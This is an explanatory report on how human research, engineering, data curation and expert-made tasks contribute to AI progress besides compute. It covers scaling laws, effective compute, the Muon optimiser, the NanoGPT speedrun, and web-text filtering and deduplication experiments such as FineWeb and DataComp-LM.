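# Human research effort and data curation as inputs to AI progress

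## What goes into an AI advance besides computing power?

The best-known input to progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is computing power, or compute: the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train, test and run a system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The other inputs are human. Researchers look for better training methods, engineers make those methods run on thousands of chips at once, and data workers and subject specialists prepare the material from which a system learns. This work is much harder to count than compute, and forecasters have mostly inferred its effect from the progress that compute does not explain.

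### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training procedure gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages, each with its own mix of data, labour and compute.

The work starts with gathering and cleaning text. Software does the sorting, using standards that people set for what counts as good text. Most companies keep the details private, so the clearest accounts come from teams that publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such team's work on a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI. The team wrote new software to find duplicates across trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), converted academic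 PDFs into plain text, and ended with a pool of 9 trillion clean tokens. They then drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool, deciding how much of each source to include and which of the better documents to repeat.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict each next token in the mix, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the human work comes before the run. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released six open models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), made its main decisions using small experiments, because pretraining uses most of the compute. The team fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) across models of several sizes, and it chose its mix of sources by predicting how a full-size model would score. The largest model then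 trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and then on another 1.9 trillion that were chosen more carefully, a step developers call mid-training.

Post-training shapes what the model can and will do. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which may be judged by human ratings of its answers or by an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The K2 Team set up tasks in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning. In each, the model interacts with an environment, such as a sandbox or a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome. Bengio and colleagues say that post-training needs only a moderate amount of compute but a lot of labour, though synthetic data, which models or other programs generate, is reducing the labour needed.

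Researchers also have to test their changes. If a small trial model does no better than chance on a hard test, the test cannot distinguish a good change from a useless one. Ettinger and colleagues pooled scores over related tasks, devised substitute measures for small models and dropped some tests that were mostly noise. This work affects how many of the team's other decisions turn out right, though it does not directly make a model more capable.

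Four kinds of human work recur across the stages:

- Research ideas: new architectures, training methods and reward schemes, and the experiments that try them out.
- Engineering: the code that keeps a long run going on thousands of chips, and the systems for data processing, reinforcement learning and testing.
- Data curation: extracting, deduplicating, filtering, mixing and rewriting training text.
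- Expert-made tasks and ratings: demonstrations, problems with checkable answers, scoring rubrics and judgements of a model's output.

Published training figures tend to leave out most of the research and data work. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ettinger and colleagues note that this period mostly covers applying their best recipe, not the research that substantial changes would need. The timeline in *K2-Horizon* likewise omits the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data and ran trial experiments.

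### What a scaling law predicts

Forecasts of AI progress center on compute because of scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of data it was trained on. Error is usually measured by the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues described loss as falling with a power of each input, with an exponent of 0.095 for data. When model size isn't a constraint, training on ten times as much text therefore lowers the loss by about a fifth, and another tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by about a fifth again.

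Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that combines size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can guess the next word every time. A/Nᵅ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/Dᵝ is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can use the formula to choose between a larger model and more text.

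Hoffmann and colleagues got a better model from the same amount of compute by making it smaller and training it on more data. Most large models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Gopher, one of these, had 280 billion parameters. The researchers used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models, more than seven points above Gopher.

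The constants in the formula (E, A, B and the two exponents) are specific to one architecture, one training procedure and one source of text. D counts tokens without regard to their content, so a trillion tokens of spam count the same as a trillion tokens of textbooks. When researchers improve the method or curators improve the text, the formula needs new constants.

### Expressing better methods and data as compute

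In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through either better algorithms or better data. An improvement's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces that compute.

The measurement takes four steps, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out under the name "compute-equivalent gain":

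1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the improvement, and record its score.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved recipe would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

*K2-Horizon* provides a rough real example of an efficiency gain. One of its models has a sparse design, which uses only part of the network for each token. It nearly matches a conventional 32-billion-parameter model from the same project, with the same training data and about one-seventh of the active parameters. Operations per token rise roughly in line with active parameters, but the efficiency gain is less than sevenfold because the sparse model performed slightly worse and the conventional one had trained on far more text than is efficient for its size.

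Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference year and later trains its successor with 10²⁵ FLOP. In the meantime, better methods and cleaner text have cut the compute needed for any given result to a third. The successor's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times that of the first model, because training compute grew tenfold and software improvements multiplied its effect by three. Getting the same result with the old methods would have taken thirty times the first model's compute. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, the tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. Forecasters usually work in logarithms, which turn the multiplied factors into a sum. On that scale, compute supplied about two-thirds of the advance in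 this example and software about a third. Thirty times the effective compute does not make a model thirty times as good, because the penalties in the scaling law shrink slowly.

Measuring human work by the equivalent increase in compute has a weakness, because the result depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human demonstrations and preferences. The extra training was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute at following instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, and nothing on many others. It used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate the human labour, so their results show the benefit of the demonstrators' work but not how much work it took.

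### How human work ended up in a remainder

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) starts from three drivers of AI progress: algorithmic innovation, data and compute. Hernandez and Brown proposed measuring algorithmic progress by the fall in the compute needed to repeat an old result. Matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. They also observed that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, and forecasters soon built on the combined measure.

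Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast estimated when developers could afford a training run comparable to that of a human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra multiplied willingness to spend, compute per dollar and length of training run to get real compute, then multiplied that by algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson's successor model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, similarly multiplies physical compute by software to get effective compute. The label "algorithmic" was already too narrow, because Davidson, in a talk from the same year, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, counted data quality, prompting strategies, tooling and "all other sources of AI progress other than compute" as software progress.

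Two terms were enough for practical reasons. An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from its size and data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. According to Ho, the standard estimates of software progress need only that figure, a measure of capability and a release date. They don't require information about how many people worked on the model or what they did. Laboratories disclose very little of that information, and estimates of their spending on data are scarce. As long as the unexplained part grew at a steady rate, a forecaster could extend the trend without knowing what that part consisted of.

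Economists have long used the Solow residual, named after Robert Solow, to measure the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour do not account for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithmic efficiency to this residual. If capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, then A is C divided by T. A new optimiser, a month of debugging, a better spam filter and ten thousand physics problems from postgraduates all raise A, and dividing C by T does not separate their effects. Data contributes to both T and A, because more text requires more training operations, while better text raises capability without changing the number of operations.

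Researchers still disagree about how much of the remainder is data, how much is method and how much is a by-product of scale, and Ho now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. The practical danger is that these inputs may stop growing together. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the more detailed current forecasts, implicitly assumes that progress in data stays proportional to progress in algorithms. One of its developers guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates a little later.

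### Flows, stocks and one-off choices

Dividing up the part of an AI advance that computing power doesn't explain requires knowing how each of the other inputs acts over time. Some inputs are flows, or amounts per period, such as the hours researchers work this year, and these end when the researchers stop working. Others are stocks left by earlier work, such as known methods, working code and cleaned datasets. Still others are one-off choices, which raise performance once and add nothing if repeated.

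Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, which gives a sense of how much know-how has accumulated. A laboratory that dismissed all its researchers would keep its share of that know-how and could apply it to larger training runs, but it would lose the improvements they would have made the following year. Know-how can also be passed on to people who did not develop it. Anyone who downloads the 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data behind *K2-Horizon* acquires years of other people's work in about a week.

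| Human input | Flow | Stock it leaves | Example of a one-off choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Researcher-hours | Known methods and scaling rules | Rebalancing model size against data |
| Engineering | Engineer-hours | Training, data and testing software | Removing a known waste of chip time |
| Data curation | Curators' hours | Cleaned corpora and the tools that made them | Filtering a raw web corpus for the first time |
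| Expert-made tasks and ratings | Experts' hours | Demonstrations, graded answers, environments | Starting to train on checkable tasks at all |

One-off choices can bring large gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the Chinchilla rebalancing was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. But such gains have limits. If code uses half of what a chip can do, engineers can at most double its speed. Developers may also reopen a settled choice when their aim changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to run a model heavily has reason to make it smaller and train it longer, and the K2 Team trained its conventional 32-billion-parameter model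 on nearly 700 tokens per parameter.

Data curation is the hardest of the four to classify. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining text is a one-time boost, while the supply of post-training data might grow with spending and lend itself to automation. They don't support this judgement with measurements. The idea of a one-time boost seems right for filtering in the narrow sense, since a team can remove the junk from a given corpus only once. It fits rewriting less well. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, and a team can keep adding such text for as long as the model still learns from each new batch.

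## What do researchers and engineers contribute?

Before researchers use a new method to train a large model, they test it in a series of trials, each larger and more expensive than the last. The trials of one method, Muon, are mostly public. Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training program that calculates how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. It came out of public speed contests in 2024, and within a year laboratories were training some of the largest open models with it.

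### From a proposal to the main training run

A model stores its parameters in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. After each batch, the training software computes a gradient for every matrix, which shows how to change each number to reduce the loss. A few patterns of change tend to dominate the gradient, so the model learns those quickly and the rest slowly. The gradient matrix G equals USVᵀ, where the numbers in S give the strength of each pattern. The Muon optimizer drops S and uses UVᵀ, which gives every pattern the same strength.

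Computing U and V exactly would take too long to be useful. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) credits Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with suggesting a shortcut that needs only repeated matrix multiplication, which chips do quickly. Up to this point the work was reading, mathematics and conversation, and needed almost no compute.

Jordan and several collaborators then worked out many of the details through small experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images on which a model trains very quickly. They wrote the code, chose which settings to vary and read the results, and the short runs let them try many versions. They learned that the strengths did not have to be exactly equal and could range from about 0.7 to 1.1, so they tuned the shortcut for speed instead of accuracy. On a small language model, Muon then needed about a third less text than the usual optimiser and added less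 than 2% to the running time.

A researcher who makes five changes at once and sees an improvement doesn't know which of them helped. To find out, researchers use ablation, which means training again without one of the changes and repeating this for each of them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) records this step in unusual detail. The company had two AI coding agents search for better optimisers over two weeks and about 10,000 runs. The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing one. Thorough ablation of the best combination then improved the result by about 20 training steps, because some of the components had been making it worse. Ablation uses a lot of compute, since each comparison is a full training run and researchers have to repeat runs to rule out luck. Researchers also have to decide which comparisons are fair.

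Ideas that work in small models are then tested in larger ones. Training a model ten times the size on ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute, so a laboratory can test only a few ideas at each larger size, and researchers have to choose which. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, reported in 2025 that the Muon optimiser needed two changes to work well on larger models: steadily shrinking the parameters, and correcting the step size for matrices of different shapes. With both changes, Muon needed about half the compute of the usual optimiser.

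Moonshot then chose Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In medium-sized trials, its engineers found that some attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, were growing out of control. This happened more often with Muon than with the usual optimiser. They added a rule that shrinks the parameters that produce a score whenever it gets too large. In the main run, nearly all the cost is compute. People decide which of the tested changes to include and watch for problems, and a bad decision can waste months.

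### Why gains at small scale disappear

How much a change improves compute efficiency can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Other changes become less useful as runs get larger. Suppose a change doubles efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the factor shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. The factor would be 1.5 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1.1 at 10²⁰ and about 0.8 at 10²¹, so a team that tested the change only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would adopt a method that is worse than the old one at 10²¹.

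The advantage of the speedrun code that included Muon appears to shrink in larger models. In October 2024 Jordan used the code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the usual size. Matching the GPT-2 of that size on a common-sense test cost $233, while the baseline code cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the usual size, the speedrun code was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, so they give only a rough idea of how much of the advantage was lost. Jordan expects some speedrun methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Such structure can make up for what a small model has not learned, but a larger model may learn it anyway.

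Other apparent gains come only from unequal tuning. If a researcher searches carefully for the best learning rate for a new method but leaves the old method on its default setting, the search may account for the whole improvement. Poor tuning can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes abandoned a new optimiser after testing it without retuning the learning rate. One of them also stopped runs before the learning rate had come down at the end of training, when much of the improvement usually appears.

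### Engineering that makes larger runs possible

Muon reaches a given result with less compute. Much of the other work in a laboratory lets the team use more compute. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and chips sit idle for lack of data. The Dwarkesh Podcast, which ran its own experiments on old and new training recipes, argues that making larger amounts of compute usable was the main contribution of research on model design between 2019 and 2025.

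Instability arises because each layer of a network can enlarge or shrink the signal passing through it, and these effects multiply. If each of 100 layers enlarges the signal by 10%, it comes out nearly 14,000 times as large. If each layer shrinks it by 10%, almost nothing is left. Normalisation prevents this by rescaling the signal to a standard size at set points in the network. Researchers have moved these points and added others inside the attention mechanism, which keeps attention scores from growing without limit. A small network may train well enough without these measures, so a small test can show no benefit from them.

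Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation a large network needs for each token by making the network sparse. They divide parts of it into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers then have to spread the experts over many chips, move tokens between them quickly and stop the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

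FlashAttention removes a memory limit in attention, where the model computes a score for each pair of tokens. A passage of 64,000 tokens has about four billion possible pairs. Older code wrote the whole table of scores to the chip's main memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the full table. The result is the same and the number of operations does not fall, so a measure based on FLOP does not capture the speedup.

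Hardware failures are routine in large training clusters. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Interruptions would come roughly every twenty minutes with ten times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip. Engineers write software that regularly saves a run's state, finds the faulty machine and restarts the run without it. Restarts must be fast, because the larger run would hardly progress if each one took half an hour.

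Forecasters can easily miss engineering work that makes larger training runs possible. They cannot calculate a compute efficiency gain over the old training recipe if that recipe fails at the larger scale. Instead, they count the larger run as growth in training compute and attribute the engineers' contribution to the chips.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where Muon was first used to train language models, is the best public record of research effort making training more efficient. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of web text, as fast as possible, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Under the rules of early 2025, they could change almost anything except the streams of training and test text, and they had to submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss met the target.

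The baseline was a 45-minute run in May 2024, in which Andrej Karpathy's code reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. By early 2025, newer code took three minutes and needed 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion. Time and text fell by almost the same factor, so the speedup came mostly from the model learning more from each token, with tokens processed only slightly faster. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the latest record, 6.7 seconds, which is about 400 times faster than the baseline.

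Only seven records cut the time by more than a fifth, according to the histories that Jordan and Brunborg give:

| Date | Time before and after | Cut | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 min | 30% | Better learning rate; a newer way to encode word order |
| October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 21% | Muon |
| October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 32% | Newer activation function, normalisation in attention, better starting values |
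| November 2024 | 10.8 to 8.2 min | 24% | Extra connections that skip layers; limits on extreme outputs |
| November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.0 min | 30% | FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention |
| 2026 | 67.6 to 39.9 s | 41% | A bundle including a new optimiser, lower-precision arithmetic and a large table of word sequences |
| October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 s | 83% | Hints about the next token from a lookup table |

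Most of the records between January 2025 and the last two in the table saved less than 2% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* sorts the changes from one stretch of 2025 into methods and engineering. By its estimates, ten changes of method, such as starting each batch at the beginning of a document, saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes, such as fetching data while the chips are busy, saved about 9 seconds.

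METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 36 contributors and 77 records up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the baseline. It sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques 3-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold, which multiply to roughly the total. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes produced about 21 of the 31-fold gain. But a contestant could adopt FlexAttention easily only because other people had done the hard work of writing it. Much of the early speed-up came from existing knowledge, and once contestants had used that up, they had to invent more. One of the first twenty records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

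Brunborg's record is an exception to the pattern of small late gains. His program builds a table showing which tokens usually follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text, about fifty times as much as was used to train the early-2025 record model. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, handle the table. On some rare passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss drops from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall gain comes from ordinary phrases. The contest doesn't test whether a model trained this way would be any better at reasoning.

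The speedrun also leaves out most of what goes into research, including hours worked and failed attempts. Prime Intellect used about 14,000 chip-hours on 10,000 runs in a separate track that counts training steps instead of time. Those runs reached 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, but a list of records would show only a few lines for them. The contest excludes data curation, because the training text is fixed, and it has no post-training. The rules also don't allow changes to how text is split into tokens. One contestant changed this in January 2025 and finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record at the time. Short runs on eight chips also don't produce the failures that engineers on large clusters spend their time on.

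### Research taste

A laboratory can test only some of its ideas, so much depends on who chooses them. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Prime Intellect's AI agents showed weak research taste. One of them waited about 74 hours between trying two optimisers that are nearly the same idea. When the company required the agents to come up with original ideas, none improved on the baseline. AI systems have since improved at this kind of search, and in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* the best of 18 models closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record.

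Output in the speedrun is very uneven. Ten people share credit for the first twenty improvements on the baseline, and two of them, Jordan and You Jiacheng, account for fourteen. This is only weak evidence about research taste, because Jordan runs the contest and nobody knows how many hours each person worked.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which a laboratory gets through experiments. It assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This implies that someone better than 84% of their colleagues has about 1.5 times the median taste. The project also surveyed 12 people on how taste is distributed. Their answers roughly fit the assumed shape, but so small a survey is weak evidence about researchers as rare as one in a thousand.

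Employers behave as if the best researchers were worth far more than the rest. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *The New York Times* reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, for about $250 million over four years. Companies also compete for groups of researchers. Google paid $2.4 billion in July 2025 to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI.

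Companies could pay such prices even if researchers did not differ enormously in talent. If a company spends $10 billion on compute, a researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $100 million to it. Hiring someone from a rival also deprives the rival of that person and brings in knowledge of which experiments failed there. Pay therefore probably overstates differences in taste. The AI Futures Project's model, however, may understate their importance because it averages the taste of a company's researchers. In the model, removing the best person from a staff of 1,000 lowers the average by only about a quarter of one per cent, but the real loss could be much larger if that person decides what the other 999 work on.

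### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for doubting the value of human insight in AI. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* concluded from seventy years of research that general methods using growing compute beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to encode how experts think, and lost to a program that relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress because it made systems less able to benefit from more compute. He identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with scale.

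The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month that the successful systems had also needed much human ingenuity. People designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and collected and labelled the images. The history of language models supports him on this point. Researchers had to invent the Transformer, then find normalisation schemes, optimisers and attention code that would work at a thousand times the original scale.

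The two arguments are compatible if Sutton's is about which human ideas last. Rules about chess openings or grammar lose their value as compute grows, while a better learning method can gain value, as the comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM suggests. This makes it hard to judge the value of research at the time it is carried out. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer looked like a sixfold improvement, and researchers had to train larger models to find out how much more it was worth.

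## How does curating text make a model better?

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can change almost anything except the training text, whereas researchers who study data curation change only the text and keep the model, the training procedure and the amount of compute fixed. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. The archive holds far more text than developers usually train on, but much of it is menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages. Because compute is fixed, training on spam leaves less of it for text from which the model could learn more.

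### From web pages to clean documents

Common Crawl supplies each page both as HTML, the code behind the page, and as ready-made plain text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that the plain text still contained too many menus, so they extracted the text from the HTML themselves, with a program they chose partly by looking at its output. To measure the effect of extraction, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in how the text had been extracted from the HTML. They averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Models trained on text from two specialised extraction programs scored 24.5 and 24.1, and the model trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7. The team adopted the program that led to the 24.1 score because it ran eight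 times as fast as the other.

Simple rules then remove the most obvious rubbish. Penedo and colleagues blocked adult sites, kept pages that a language detector rated as probably English, and dropped pages with too much repetition, which left 36 trillion tokens. Deciding how strict such rules should be takes experiments. One rule used to build C4, an older dataset, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. It helped more than any other C4 rule on one test, but it removed about 30% of the text. To find milder rules, Penedo's team computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse sample of web text, and found 16 possible rules that would mostly remove text from the worse sample. They trained models to test all 16 and kept three. One of these drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed 22% of the tokens and raised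 the average score by about 1%.

Filtering rules written for prose can throw out useful pages of code or mathematics, where few lines end in a full stop. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore sorted web pages into English prose, science, code and mathematics, then filtered each group by its own rules.

The next step, deduplication, removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find, but many web pages differ only in a date or a heading. MinHash, a common method for finding near-copies, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the software records the smallest. The probability that two documents get the same smallest number equals their overlap, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two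 documents as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. Two documents with overlap s meet this test with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the method catches about 77% of pairs with an overlap of 0.75 but only about 5% of pairs with an overlap of 0.5.

Removing more copies does not always help. When the FineWeb team deduplicated across all 96 snapshots of the web, they were left with 4 trillion tokens, and their models barely improved. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked better. To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot and found that the 10% of its text that had survived full deduplication was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and get copied, so removing copies affects them most. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues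 (2025) found the same pattern in another dataset. They kept one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates, discarding over 96% of the documents. A model trained on the remaining text scored 45.8 on the 22 tasks, against 41.7 for a model trained on a random sample of the fully deduplicated text.

### Training a quality classifier

A page of empty marketing copy can pass every rule about punctuation and repetition. *FLUX* (2026) distinguishes such "semantically weak content" from plain noise. To remove it, curators train a classifier, a small program that scores each document:

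1. People choose a set of examples that they consider good, called seeds, and add a random sample of web pages for contrast.
2. The classifier learns to tell the seeds from the web pages, using the words in each document or a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It gives every page in the crawl a score, and the curators keep the highest-scoring part, often a tenth.
4. The curators train identical models on differently filtered text and compare their test scores. If the results are poor, they change the seeds or the cut-off and try again.

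Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of this kind. They built a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed a training recipe for each of several model sizes, from 412 million to 7 billion parameters. When they compared filters, models trained on text that had passed only the rules scored 27.5 points. Asking a language model whether each document was useful raised the score to 28.6. The best score, 30.2, came from filtering with fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words.

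The choice of seeds mattered more than the choice of classifier. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the seeds were Wikipedia articles. It scored 41.0 when the seeds combined popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with instructions and answers written for training chatbots. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered this score to 38.7. Few people would have guessed that seeds that included Reddit posts would work better than an encyclopaedia, and the team found that human ratings of document quality were of limited use. People still decided which seeds to try and which tests to use, but they chose the best seeds from the test results.

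FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues released in the same month, used a language model to label the examples. Meta's Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team instructed it to focus on school-level knowledge, to keep it from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, used it to score the whole dataset, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which contained 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. To compare the filtered and unfiltered data, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

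Testing accounts for much of the cost. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models for their comparisons, which took about 80,000 chip-hours, or $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, found a cheaper check. Instead of training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, they took one that was nearly finished and trained it on another 10 billion, 30% of them from the text under test. This took 110 chip-hours instead of 1,200, so they could try many sets of seeds. For the final comparison, they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each of three datasets, all drawn from the same web pages:

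| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Average of nine tests | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

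The two ARC tests account for about two-thirds of Ultra-FineWeb's gain over FineWeb, while scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande hardly changed. Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped the first time but not the second. Keeping only the pages that several classifiers accepted raised the average score to 46.3.

Small experiments are a fairly good guide to larger ones. When Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods, the scores of 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models. For 2.8-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.98. There are exceptions, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens of training but lost to it after 380 billion.

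### Mixing in other sources

Developers often add books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code to filtered web text. Li and colleagues tested a common mixture in which such sources make up a third of the data. The mixture raised a model's score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, which is loosely filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text had been strictly filtered with their best classifier. On these tests, at least, the added sources were better training data than C4 but worse than the strictly filtered text.

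The tests mostly measured general knowledge and language understanding, so they captured little of what a model learns from code. When the team trained a larger model meant for programming and mathematics as well, they added special datasets for both. The final model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The two models also differed in their training recipes, so the text alone can't explain this result.

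### What "quality" means

Xie argues in *What is data quality?* that quality depends on what people will use the model for. Good text for a model that writes code differs from good text for one that answers legal questions. A curator also cannot judge a dataset by adding up the merits of its documents. If the web held a million copies of its best page, a program that picked the million best documents would pick only copies of that page. Xie therefore defines quality as a property of the whole process that produces a dataset, and measures it by how well a model trained on the result does at the relevant tasks.

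Experiments on classifiers support this view. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered at many levels of strictness. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering usually made the models worse at predicting the seeds, while their test scores continued to rise. This conflicts with many curators' assumption that a classifier finds text that resembles the seeds, since training on such text should make a model better at predicting them.

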